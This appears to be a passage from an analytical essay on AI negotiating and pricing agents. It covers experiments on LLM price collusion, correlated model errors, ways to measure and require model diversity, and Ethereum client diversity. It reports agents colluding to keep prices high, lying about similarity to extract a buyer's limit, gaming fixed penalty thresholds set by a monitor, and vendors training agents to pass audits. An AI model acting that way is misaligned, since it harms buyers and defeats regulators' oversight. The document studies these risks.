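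An agent could also exploit this tendency by lying. A supplier's agent might claim to be 95% similar to the buyer's agent, hoping to learn the buyer's limit. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use invented similarity scores to manipulate deployed agents. The danger of larger cartels is less clear, since the models found it much harder to cooperate when a game had more than two players.

### Which differences lower prices

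Most of the evidence on pricing algorithms comes from markets where every seller uses the same algorithm. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had two simple learning programs, called Q-learners, compete on price. A Q-learner keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level, and when one cut its price, the other punished the cut before both returned to the higher price.

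In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market and told them to maximize long-run profit. Lee recounts that the agents reached high prices quickly and without communicating. Their written plans included concerns about price wars, and the wording of the prompt affected how high the prices were.

Keppo and colleagues tested whether such collusion survives when the sellers differ. Their agents ran on an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. The prompts told patient agents to value future profit almost as much as current profit, and impatient agents to consider only the current round. Each pairing played ten games of up to 1,000 rounds. The competitive price was $1.47 and the price that would maximize joint profit was $1.92.

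| The two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Both impatient | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| One unable to see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and a Q-learner that had stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and a Q-learner that was still learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Models with 32 and 14 billion parameters | $1.78 | 21% |

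Keppo and colleagues interpret the 10% for unequal patience as evidence that differences disrupt collusion. But 10% is close to the average of 22% and 0%, as one would expect if each impatient seller pulled prices down and the mixture had no extra effect. In a smaller check with GPT-5 mini, two patient sellers charged 57% above the competitive price and two impatient ones charged 29% below it, which averages to 14% above. The mixed pair charged 36% above, so it colluded more than that average.

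The lower price under unequal data may likewise come from the missing information rather than the difference between the sellers, because the experiment had no market in which neither seller could see the other's prices. Unequal data also had a smaller effect with GPT-5 mini, leaving prices 42% above the competitive level.

The pairing with Q-learners is better evidence for diversity, because each type of program can keep prices high with its own kind. The language model held its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learner kept moving its price and didn't respond. However, the researchers had trained the Q-learners against each other until their strategies had not changed for 100,000 rounds. Q-learners need far more than 1,000 rounds to learn, so the ones that could still learn had little time to adapt to a new partner. These pairs also never settled, so the table shows the lower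 of the two sellers' prices in the last round, which makes collusion look weaker.

Only the last pairing in the table used two different language models, and it hardly lowered prices. The sellers took longer to settle, 458 rounds on average instead of 195, but the larger model then led and the smaller one followed. The two models were closely related, so this result is weak evidence about models from different developers.

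The number of sellers may matter less than these experiments suggest. Keppo and colleagues report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level with three, four and five patient sellers. But they compare all of these prices with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. Using the same demand formula, Lee calculates a competitive price of $1.33 for four sellers. The four sellers' average price of $1.63 was about 23% above that, much the same percentage as with two sellers.

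### Four models in one market

Lee tests model diversity more directly, because the sellers had the same goal and information and differed only in their models. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds and could see everyone's prices from the last 20 rounds. They ran on the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. Each market used one, two or all four of the models in equal numbers, and each of the 11 possible combinations ran 20 times.

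Each seller had a strong incentive to undercut the others. When all four charged $2.05, the price that maximized their joint profit, each earned 0.20 per round. If one cut its price to $1.50, it earned 0.34 and each rival earned 0.08.

In the table, a collusion score of 0 means the sellers earned the competitive profit and 1 means they earned as much as a monopoly would. The last column gives the same models' average score in markets of their own.

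| Models in the market | Average price | Collusion score | Same models in separate markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 | – |
| Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 | – |
| DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 | – |
| GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 | – |
| Gemini and Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | $1.82 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | $1.56 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Gemini and GPT | $2.06 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
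| Claude and GPT | $1.55 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | $1.55 | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | $1.41 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Mixed markets scored 0.31 on average and uniform ones 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding Gemini raised the score and adding GPT mostly lowered it, so which models took part mattered more than how many. Only the market with all four models scored significantly lower than its uniform counterparts. That result remained significant on only one of Lee's two tests after a correction for testing seven mixtures.

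The concentration index H is 1 in the uniform markets, 0.5 in the markets with two models and 0.25 in the market with four. The average collusion scores were 0.40, 0.36 and 0.02 respectively. The low score in the four-model market might mean that diversity works only when no model holds half the market, but it might also be due to GPT, which was in the only four-model combination and disrupted every market it was in.

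Markets settled in 102 of 120 runs without GPT and in only 11 of 100 runs with it. Sellers running on GPT kept adjusting toward their rivals' latest prices, and the rivals kept responding. When all four sellers ran on GPT, prices usually drifted above even the monopoly price, so the negative score doesn't mean that buyers paid low prices.

Buyers paid less in mixed markets, but mainly because of GPT. The average price was $2.08 in markets with one model, $1.77 in those with two and $1.41 in the one with all four. Without the markets that included GPT, the averages were $1.90 with one model and $1.82 with two.

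High prices lasted largely because the sellers had mostly stopped reacting to their rivals; punishment doesn't explain them well. Gemini and Claude both opened high and came down quickly, but after about 30 rounds they almost stopped changing their prices. When a rival newly undercut them after that, Gemini's sellers cut their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude's only 18%. In four of the 20 runs with Gemini alone, the sellers stayed at the opening price of $3.00 and each earned less than half the competitive profit, which looks more like a failure to find a good price than like a successful cartel.

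The sellers that led prices up also profited less than those that followed. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini's sellers charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek's charged $1.79. The six-cent difference gave DeepSeek's sellers a profit score of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini's. A regulator who targeted the firm that led prices up would therefore be targeting the one that profited less.

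This gives sellers a reason to switch from Gemini to DeepSeek. If they all switched, the market would no longer be diverse, but it would also lose most of its collusion, with a collusion score of about 0.24. This assumes that each switch is profitable, and Lee did not test markets with three sellers on one model and one on another.

### Fines and prohibitions

Results on mixing models were similar in a different kind of market. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two firms repeatedly chose how much to produce of two products, and prices fell as total output rose. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply. The firms could collude by dividing the market, so that each left one product almost entirely to the other.

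The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). They tested three models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, pairing each model with a copy of itself and with each of the others. Some firms had no rule against collusion, some had a written prohibition in their prompts, and some faced penalties. The table shows the average score for the three pairs of each type.

| | No rule | Written prohibition | Penalties |
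|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of copies | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.84 |
| Mixed pairs | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |

Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of copies of the same model under every rule. Penalties made a far larger difference than mixing models did. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without a rule, 44% with the prohibition and 6% with penalties.

An ordinary program, with no language model, applied the penalties. It monitored the record of each firm's production for signs such as one firm dominating a product. It first gave a warning, then took between 35% and 100% of the firm's profit for the round, and as a last resort suspended the firm. Over 90 runs it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

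Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that penalties deter collusion if the chance of detection times the penalty is at least the extra profit. If high prices earn each pump supplier an extra $1,000 a week and a regulator has a 50% chance of catching them each week, each supplier's fine needs to be at least $2,000. A fine of this size deters any agent that responds to profit, whichever model it uses.

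The penalties may be less effective in practice than they look. The program penalized firms for much the same signs that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms that colluded in some other way could have avoided the penalties without being counted as colluding. The researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds.

The failure of the written prohibition conflicts with a result from Keppo and colleagues. In their market, a prompt that told two patient GPT-5 mini agents to avoid collusion reduced prices from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. In the market with two products, pairs of GPT-5 mini agents colluded more with a prohibition than without one (a score of 3.60 instead of 2.93). One possible reason is that a seller who sets prices can obey by charging less, while a firm that makes one product more cheaply may see specialization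 as normal business, even if the prompt forbids dividing the market. As with instructions about fairness, the effect of a prohibition in the prompt is hard to predict.

### Whether shared protocols help cartels

A shared negotiation protocol could make collusion easier if it shows suppliers what their rivals charge. If it published every deal, a pump supplier's chance of detecting a rival's price cut might rise from 25% to nearly 100%. The patience needed for collusion would then fall from 0.8 to about 0.5, so more suppliers would find colluding worthwhile.

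American antitrust authorities had a similar concern about RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to Keppo and colleagues, the Department of Justice's settlement with the company targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing algorithms. Their experiment gives some support to that approach, since prices fell when one seller lost access to its rival's past prices. But landlords who used RealPage shared both software and data, so the effects of the two can't be separated in this case.

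Assad and colleagues (2024) found that where two German petrol stations competed, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Keppo and colleagues suggest that collusion may therefore require similar algorithms. The study doesn't establish this, because it didn't compare pairs of stations using the same software with pairs using different software. Stations with different software might also have raised their margins.

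Rival suppliers could also pay each other to keep prices high, using the kind of contract that raised cooperation most in CoopEval. Tewolde says he and his colleagues are now studying whether such mechanisms can support useful cooperation without helping agents collude against third parties.

A shared protocol can also help regulators by providing a reliable record of what firms did, which the program that fined colluding firms needed. Suppliers could use the same record to monitor one another if they were able to read it. A protocol could avoid much of this problem by sending the terms of each deal to a regulator immediately and keeping them from rival suppliers.

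### What a test with negotiators would need

In these pricing and production games, a formula stands in for the buyers, so nobody haggles, refuses an unfair price or plays one supplier off against another. The sellers also see their rivals' decisions for many rounds, whereas a purchasing agent can ask four suppliers for quotes in private. Collusion may therefore be harder in bargaining. But the sellers in these games can't send each other messages, and negotiating agents often can, which might make collusion easier.

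A direct test would have several suppliers' agents negotiate repeatedly with several buyers' agents. Researchers would need to vary the models on each side separately, because a mix among the suppliers might prevent a cartel, while different models on opposite sides of a negotiation might prevent collusion against the principals. Every agent should have the same goal and the same kind of information. Otherwise, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the models from the effect of patience or data. They would also need to run a market with each model alone for comparison, as in Lee's experiment.

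Researchers would have to count deals as well as compare the prices buyers pay, because a mixed market could break up a cartel and still leave buyers worse off if more negotiations ended in impasse. To look for collusion against principals, they could give each buyer's agent a secret limit and check whether suppliers come closer to it when their agents run on the same model as the buyer's. They should also read the messages, since a supplier may have guessed well.

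Such a test would need many more runs than existing tests have used. In Lee's markets, the collusion score typically varied from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a test would need about 175 runs of each combination, rather than Lee's 20, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15.

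## Whether model diversity can be required, measured and kept

A rule that requires different models has to define what counts as different. The easiest test is whether they come from different vendors, but software engineers have long known that separate authors often make the same mistakes.

### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority decides each result. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, at least two of them fail together in only about three cases in a million.

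*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities wrote programs from the same specification without talking to one another. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random cases. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometric calculations, caused most of the shared failures.

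Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined 23 models with five agent systems, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and had each combination write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together in 429 of the million cases, whereas 115 would be expected if their failures were independent.

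Most of the faulty programs had the same error. Some launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs checked this using the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than one just wide enough for the outer two, which would also contain the third.

Changing the agent system made little difference. Among programs that failed at least once, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent system (65%) and 87 of 158 pairs from different systems (55%). These counts imply that 16 of the 21 faulty programs all failed on exactly the same inputs.

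Majority voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. But without one very bad program, the single-program average was about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program.

The missile program is a single task, whereas *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming problems and 12 models. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible gain. Using different models therefore helps, but a calculation that assumes independent failures gives more than twice the actual benefit.

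### How often language models share an error

The same pattern appears when models answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models answering questions with four options, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. Across 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

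In the smaller set, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement by only about two percentage points, and accuracy mattered more. In the researchers' regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on about 74% of their shared errors, even if they come from different companies. A market that replaces weak models with strong ones could therefore become less diverse even if it keeps every vendor.

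Models from different vendors can also be near-duplicates. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Five or six firms with unrelated rankings would leave out a similar share. Some agreement between firms is desirable, since every firm should reject an unsuitable applicant.

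Measuring shared errors takes many tests with known answers, so an easier way to predict them would be useful. One candidate is semantic similarity, or how close two models' answers are in meaning. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compares it with a measure based on file compression. Tieman and Markou gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model.

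A compression program shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. Suppose one answer compresses to 400 bytes, another to 500, and the two joined together to 700. The distance between them is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. If they shared more patterns, the joined text might compress to 520 bytes, and the distance would be 0.24. The researchers also shuffled the bytes in each answer and measured the distances again, which let them remove the part of the distance that comes only from using different characters.

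They then checked both measures against the models' wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks, scoring shared errors from 0 (the level expected by chance) to 1 (the maximum). Semantic distance did not help predict shared errors, since the score was about 0.14 for both the most similar and the most different pairs. With the compression measure, the score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different.

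The compression measure is still a weak predictor. After Tieman and Markou adjusted for the models' capability and semantic distance, it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how pairs ranked on shared errors. An auditor could use it to choose which pairs to test first, but not to certify that two models fail independently. Tieman and Markou's scores also look lower than Kim and colleagues' results, partly because Tieman and Markou's definition of chance already allows for wrong answers that many models choose.

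### How five vendors can count as two

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that auditors should measure independence for each pair of systems. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, calls a reviewer independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two firms can meet all three conditions and still share blind spots because they license the same model. Even models from different vendors usually learn from overlapping public data.

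An auditor could run every negotiating agent through the same test negotiations against the same opponents. Because the auditor would set what each deal is worth to both sides, it could tell when an agent had failed, for example by accepting a contract that loses money or walking away from a good deal. It could also record how each agent bargains. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues) proposes two suitable measures, one for the timing of an agent's concessions and one for their rigidity. Agents that concede in the same way are probably open to the same tactics, even if they have never failed on the same test.

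Suppose five vendors each have a fifth of the market, and each vendor's agent fails 50 of 1,000 tests. If the failures were independent, any two agents would both fail about 2.5 of the tests. Suppose the auditor finds that every pair has 20 failures in common. The correlation between two agents' failures is then

ρ = (0.020 − 0.05²)/(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.37.

The variance formula for shared failures turns this into an effective number of models, which is the number of equal, independent models that would produce the same swings in the market's failure rate:

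effective number = 1/[ρ + (1 − ρ)H].

With H = 0.2, the result is 1/(0.37 + 0.63 × 0.2), or about 2, so the five vendors protect the market about as well as two independent ones would.

| Market | Effective number of models |
|---|---|
| Five equal vendors, independent failures | 5.0 |
| Five equal vendors, correlation 0.37 | 2.0 |
| Countless tiny vendors, correlation 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Five equal vendors, three on one base model and two on another, the bases independent | 1.9 |
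| The same, with a correlation of 0.37 between the bases | 1.4 |

The last two rows assume that agents on the same base model always fail together. For a real market, the auditor would measure the correlation for each pair of models, multiply it by the two models' market shares and add up the results, counting each model's correlation with itself as 1. The effective number is 1 divided by that sum.

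Good agents are hard to audit because they rarely fail. If two agents each failed ten of 1,000 tests, with four failures in common, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Harder tests produce more failures to compare, but those failures may correlate differently from failures in everyday trade. Nogueira and colleagues therefore analyze ordinary tests and edge cases separately.

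Ghanem proposes a simpler ratio for cases where one agent checks another's work. It divides the checker's miss rate on errors the other agent let through by its miss rate on planted errors. If a checking agent overlooks 8% of the bad clauses that the firm's own negotiating agent lets through, but only 2% of those that auditors plant in contracts, the ratio is 4. Independent agents would have a ratio of 1.

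Vendors might train their agents to pass the tests, so the auditor would need to keep the tests secret and replace them often. The compression measure may be especially easy to fool, because a vendor could tell its agent to write in an unusual style without changing how it bargains.

### Caps on a model's share

A regulator or a large trading platform could limit the share of negotiations that any one model handles. H is the average of the models' shares, with each share weighted by itself, so it can't exceed the largest share. A cap of 30% therefore keeps H at or below 0.3.

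Competition authorities already use this index for companies. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, US agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 0.01 and leaves it above 0.18. The guidelines apply only to mergers, so a company may still grow by winning customers. A cap on models would go further, because a vendor at its limit would have to turn away customers who preferred its model and would have less reason to cut its price.

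The easiest way around a cap is to sell one model under several names, or to license it to other companies that make small changes. The regulator would have to count these products as one base model, so vendors would need to disclose which base model each product uses. Auditors could look for undisclosed copies by checking whether products fail in the same ways.

### Procurement rules

Governments and large firms could require variety in the agents they buy. A ministry that negotiates thousands of supply contracts might insist on at least two base models, with none handling more than 70% of the work. Without the 70% limit, the ministry could comply by giving a second model 1% of the contracts, which would leave its own H at 0.98. With the limit, its H is at most 0.58.

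Some existing rules on technology suppliers address dependence on a single supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers banks and other financial firms. Before signing a contract for an important service, these firms must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and weigh alternatives such as using several suppliers. They must also keep a register of their technology contracts. European authorities directly oversee the suppliers they consider critical, but the law doesn't cap any supplier's market share. The EU's 2020 guidance on 5G network security recommends that phone operators avoid depending on a single equipment maker.

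Using two suppliers may not be enough to ensure diversity. In the early 1980s, IBM wanted a second source for the Intel processors in its personal computers, so Intel licensed the design to AMD. This protected IBM if one company's factory stopped, but any flaw in Intel's design would have been in both companies' chips. Similarly, using two AI vendors that resell the same model protects a buyer if one vendor's service stops, but not from flaws in the model.

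A buyer's rule also diversifies only the models that buyer uses. If every firm splits its work equally between the same two models, each firm complies, but H for the whole market is still 0.5.

### Matching rules on a platform

A platform could also pair a buyer's agent only with sellers' agents that run on a different model, which would make it harder for two copies of the same model to collude against their principals. But pairing agents this way doesn't change how many run on each model, so it can't reduce the number that fail when a model fails.

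Model diversity can even spread a fault across more negotiations. Suppose half the buyers and half the sellers use model X, the rest use model Y, and X misreads a common clause.

| Pairing | Both agents misread the clause | One does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Always different models | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always the same model | 50% | 0% | 50% |

When different models are paired, every negotiation includes one agent that understands the clause and one that misunderstands it. This pairing is the best choice if the agent that understands points out the mistake, but the worst if one confused agent is enough to ruin a deal.

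Users could evade a matching rule by lying about which model they use or by trading elsewhere. A platform can prevent the lying by running the agents itself, as Anthropic did in its staff market.

### Varied instructions on one model

The easiest option is to keep one model and vary its instructions, which any firm or developer could do without a regulator. In *Project Deal*, telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, but instructions did affect results in a much larger experiment. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o mini, and the agents held about 120,000 negotiations with one another. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but claimed less value in the deals they made, while those with more dominant instructions claimed more.

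The two results may differ because the contestants could put more effort into their instructions. They could test them and had five days to refine the final version, whereas Anthropic's participants gave theirs in an interview of less than ten minutes. Vaccaro and colleagues also chose their model partly because it followed instructions faithfully.

Different bargaining styles would protect a market against a tactic that exploits one predictable habit, such as always proposing the midpoint, but they are less likely to prevent agents from misreading the same clause. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, the gain from voting depended much more on the choice of models than on the style of the prompt. A rule that only counted different instructions would also be easy to evade, because a firm could reword the same instruction 100 times.

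A developer could go further and train several models on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes when this helps. Some errors come from chance during training, so another training run may avoid them. If the training method is stable enough, the probability that every run makes such an error shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. Other errors come from gaps in the data, which more training runs can't fill.

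Suppose one contract in 1,000 contains an unusual clause. A training set of 1,000 contracts has a 37% chance of including no example of it. If the clause is missing, every model trained on that set could misread it in the same way. With 5,000 contracts, the chance of having no example falls to 0.7%.

### Who bears the cost

Under a cap, some people have to use a model they wouldn't have chosen. In the mixed runs of *Project Deal*, a lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus sold it and $35 when the weaker Haiku did. Participants in the real run averaged about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. Based on Anthropic's estimates of how the choice of model affected prices, someone represented by Haiku in that many trades would have lost about $14 on goods worth about $108.

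Their trading partners would have gained that $14, so the market as a whole loses money only when deals fail. Mixing models does not necessarily cause such losses. *GLEE* (2024), the benchmark of economic games between language models, found no difference in efficiency or fairness between pairs using the same model and pairs using different ones.

People who lose out may not complain. Anthropic asked participants to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. A regulator that imposed a cap would therefore have to compare prices itself rather than rely on complaints.

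Larger differences in capability probably make the problem worse. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports on more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. More capable agents increased the two sides' combined gains but also extracted more from weaker opponents. Unequal capability did less harm in negotiations over treaties than in those over items or budgets.

A rule could reduce this unfairness by accepting only models of similar capability. But more accurate models tend to share more errors, so a market that admitted only the best models might gain little protection from having several. A platform could instead assign models at random for each negotiation. Everyone would sometimes have the weaker agent, but the losses would roughly even out over many deals, so this would work better for a firm with thousands of contracts than for someone selling a house.

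### Whether a mix would survive free choice

Without a rule requiring it, diversity would last only if users had their own reasons to choose different models. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues treated the choice of agent as a game in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. They had nine versions of language models and several simpler programs bargain over how to divide items that each side valued differently. From the results, they calculated which choices would be stable, meaning that no user could gain by switching to another agent.

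OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best balance between total value and fairness, and were also the hardest to exploit. Cautious users would therefore have had good reason to choose the same developer. Madmon and Tennenholtz's analysis of the *GLEE* data also suggests a trend toward concentration, since free choice led to a pairing of two Claude models. If the two sides of such a market are equally large, H is 0.5 by model but 1 by developer.

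Exploitation could preserve some variety. Smithline and colleagues found that a rigid strategy exposed systematic weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models. As in the $100 example, a market could then settle into a mix of rigid and flexible agents. But this would be a mix of tactics, not necessarily of models, since one model could use both tactics if given different instructions.

Concentration may also be slower if users don't notice that their model bargains badly. Participants in *Project Deal* couldn't tell that Haiku was costing them money, so many might have kept it. But a firm with thousands of contracts can compare prices and switch, which would leave the weaker models mostly to individuals and small businesses.

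Models can become more alike even if a cap holds market shares steady. Suppose five vendors each keep a fifth of the market, but the correlation between their models' failures rises from 0.2 to 0.5 as they train on more of the same data. H stays at 0.2, while the effective number of models falls from 2.8 to 1.7. A regulator would notice this fall only if auditors repeated the failure tests whenever vendors updated their models.

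## Which parts to standardize and which to diversify

Keeping several models in a market can cause a few more impasses every day, and it helps mainly on the rare days when a model fails. A shared protocol changes that trade-off because it can make different models better at reaching deals with each other.

### When diversity pays for itself

This simplified illustration uses invented numbers and is not a published model. Suppose two agents reach an impasse with probability p if they run on the same model and q if they run on different models. In a market with concentration index H, the impasse rate is then Hp + (1 − H)q.

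As in the variance formula, each model also fails on a fraction f of days, and ρ is the correlation between two models' failures. The unit of loss is a day on which every deal ends in impasse. A day on which every agent fails causes a loss of C units. C can be well above 1, because a bad contract can do more harm than no contract and firms in trouble can make each other's problems worse.

Suppose too that the damage grows with the square of the failed share, so that the failure of half the market costs a quarter of C. The average daily loss is then

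loss = Hp + (1 − H)q + C(f² + f(1 − f)[ρ + (1 − ρ)H]).

A lower H means more impasses if q is above p, but smaller joint failures. Diversity pays if

C·f(1 − f)(1 − ρ) > q − p.

If q = 10%, p = 4%, f = 1% and ρ = 0.2, C must exceed about 7.6, meaning that a day of total failure must do more damage than about 7.6 days without any deals. Raising ρ to 0.6 raises the threshold to 15.2, because different models then fail together more often and offer less protection.

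If a shared protocol cuts q to 6%, the first threshold falls from 7.6 to about 2.5. The table shows the average daily loss for ρ = 0.2, as a percentage of a day without deals. It assumes that the protocol itself never fails.

| | One model | Five equal models | Five equal models and a shared protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 5 | 9.0% | 10.6% | 7.4% |
| C = 10 | 14.0% | 12.5% | 9.3% |

When C is 5, mixing the models is a mistake without the protocol and an improvement with it.

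The condition does not depend on H, so if a second model is worth having, a hundredth is too. But the benefit of each added model shrinks quickly. Two models with equal shares provide half of the possible reduction in H, five provide 80% and ten provide 90%. Since each extra model also needs testing, and some will bargain worse than the best one, a market would probably stop at a handful of models.

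An impasse rate of 10% is high for current models. In the supply-chain experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, only 1.1% of all negotiations failed. If q exceeded p by one percentage point, C would only have to exceed about 1.3. If q is no higher than p, as the resource-sharing experiment suggests for some tasks, diversity is worthwhile in this model however small C is, as long as failures do some damage and are not perfectly correlated.

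This result depends heavily on the assumption that damage grows with the square of the failed share. If damage were proportional to the failed share, the average loss from failures would be C·f whatever the mix, and the only effect of diversity would be to add impasses when q is above p. Proportional damage is probably a better description of Anthropic's staff market than of a supply chain.

### When the protocol itself fails

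Suppose the protocol fails on a fraction g of days and takes every deal with it. Adopting it pays if

(1 − H) × (the cut in q) > g·C.

With five equal models and a cut of four percentage points, the left side is 3.2%. If C is 10, the protocol can fail on at most 0.32% of days, or about once a year. If C is 100, it can fail at most about once in nine years. So a market where total failure would be catastrophic has more reason to mix its models, but it also needs a much more reliable protocol, which favors a short one with few features.

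The four-point cut is optimistic on present evidence. Albayaydh and Zhao had two small Llama models negotiate over how to divide two goods, each with a copy of itself. About 97% of one model's negotiations and 93% of the other's ended in a deal when they used free text, and all of them did when they used a structured protocol. But each figure comes from 30 negotiations, so the difference is one or two failed negotiations per model and could be chance.

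The deals also fell well short of the best joint value. Each side valued a different good more, and splitting both goods evenly would have produced 75% of that value. With the protocol, the models achieved between 76% and 84%. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) similarly found that a template made models' proposed exchanges easier to read but no more effective.

### One specification and several programs: Ethereum

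Ethereum, a public ledger of transactions, already combines a common standard with deliberately diverse software. Thousands of computers keep their copies of the ledger in agreement without a central operator. Validators deposit ether, the ledger's currency, and vote on each new block of transactions. *Client diversity*, a page in Ethereum's documentation, explains that separate teams write the software, known as clients, in different programming languages but to the same specification. Each validator needs a consensus client, which handles voting, and an execution client, which processes transactions.

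In eth2book's *Diversity*, Benjamin Edgington explains why a client's share of the deposits matters. A block becomes final, or practically irreversible, once validators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it. The network can therefore still finalize blocks if a client with 30% of the deposits crashes, but not if the client has 40%. In the second case, the network drains the absent validators' deposits. Once those have shrunk from 40 units to 30, the other validators' 60 units make up two-thirds of the total, and blocks can become final again.

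A client with more than two-thirds is more dangerous, because a bug could lead its users to finalize an invalid block by themselves, possibly within 13 minutes. Validators who then tried to return to the correct chain would lose part of their deposits.

On December 4, 2025, nearly every computer running Prysm, one of Ethereum's consensus clients, ran out of resources while checking outdated votes. *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developer Offchain Labs, reports that participation fell as low as 75% and 18.5% of blocks were missing. Ethereum's users noticed little. Prysm had held about 31% of the network in October, and if it had held more than a third, the failure would have stopped blocks from becoming final. The market became more concentrated afterwards, and Offchain Labs estimated that the rival client Lighthouse might now have more than 56%.

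Diversity worked less well in May 2023, when a similar flood of old votes overloaded both Prysm and Teku, a client from another team. Participation fell to 40% one day and 31% the next, and blocks stopped becoming final for about 25 minutes the first day and about an hour the second. Lighthouse stayed up because it was designed to ignore the old votes. Using clients from separate teams does not guarantee that their designs will differ in this way. Offchain Labs concedes that ignoring the votes was the better choice on those days, but argues that it would have caused trouble if the network had split into competing versions.

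Separate teams can also make the same configuration mistake. In February 2025, an upgrade broke Holesky, one of Ethereum's test networks. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* reports that three of the five execution-client teams had not set the correct address for validator deposits. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* says that a supermajority of the network then voted for an invalid block. On the main network in October 2025, those three clients had shares of 41%, 38% and 16%, which gives an H of 0.34 for execution clients. Counting the three as one client would raise H to 0.90.

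Nine days later, the same upgrade disrupted a second test network, Sepolia. This time the problem seems to have been in the common rules. In *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap*, van der Wijden (2025) explains that Sepolia's deposit contract produced a kind of record that his team's client, Geth, did not expect, and the network began producing many empty blocks. The Ethereum Foundation's *Sepolia Pectra incident* (2025) told users of all five execution clients to upgrade, but said the fault could not occur on the main network. More clients would not have helped with this kind of failure, which is the kind g represents.

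Ethereum's specification determines which blocks are valid, so two correct clients should always agree. This gives them a large advantage over negotiating agents, which have no specification that determines the best offer. But once a market has chosen the Nash solution, the correct answer for A and B is $50.

### What to share and what to vary

Agents need to match only where a mismatch would itself block a deal. Two agents must share a definition of acceptance, for example, but they can use different models to read contracts.

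| Layer | Share or vary | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Message format | Share | Prevents misreadings |
| Rules for offers and acceptance | Share | Both sides know when they have a deal |
| Deadlines and order of offers | Set by each market | They shift money from one side to the other |
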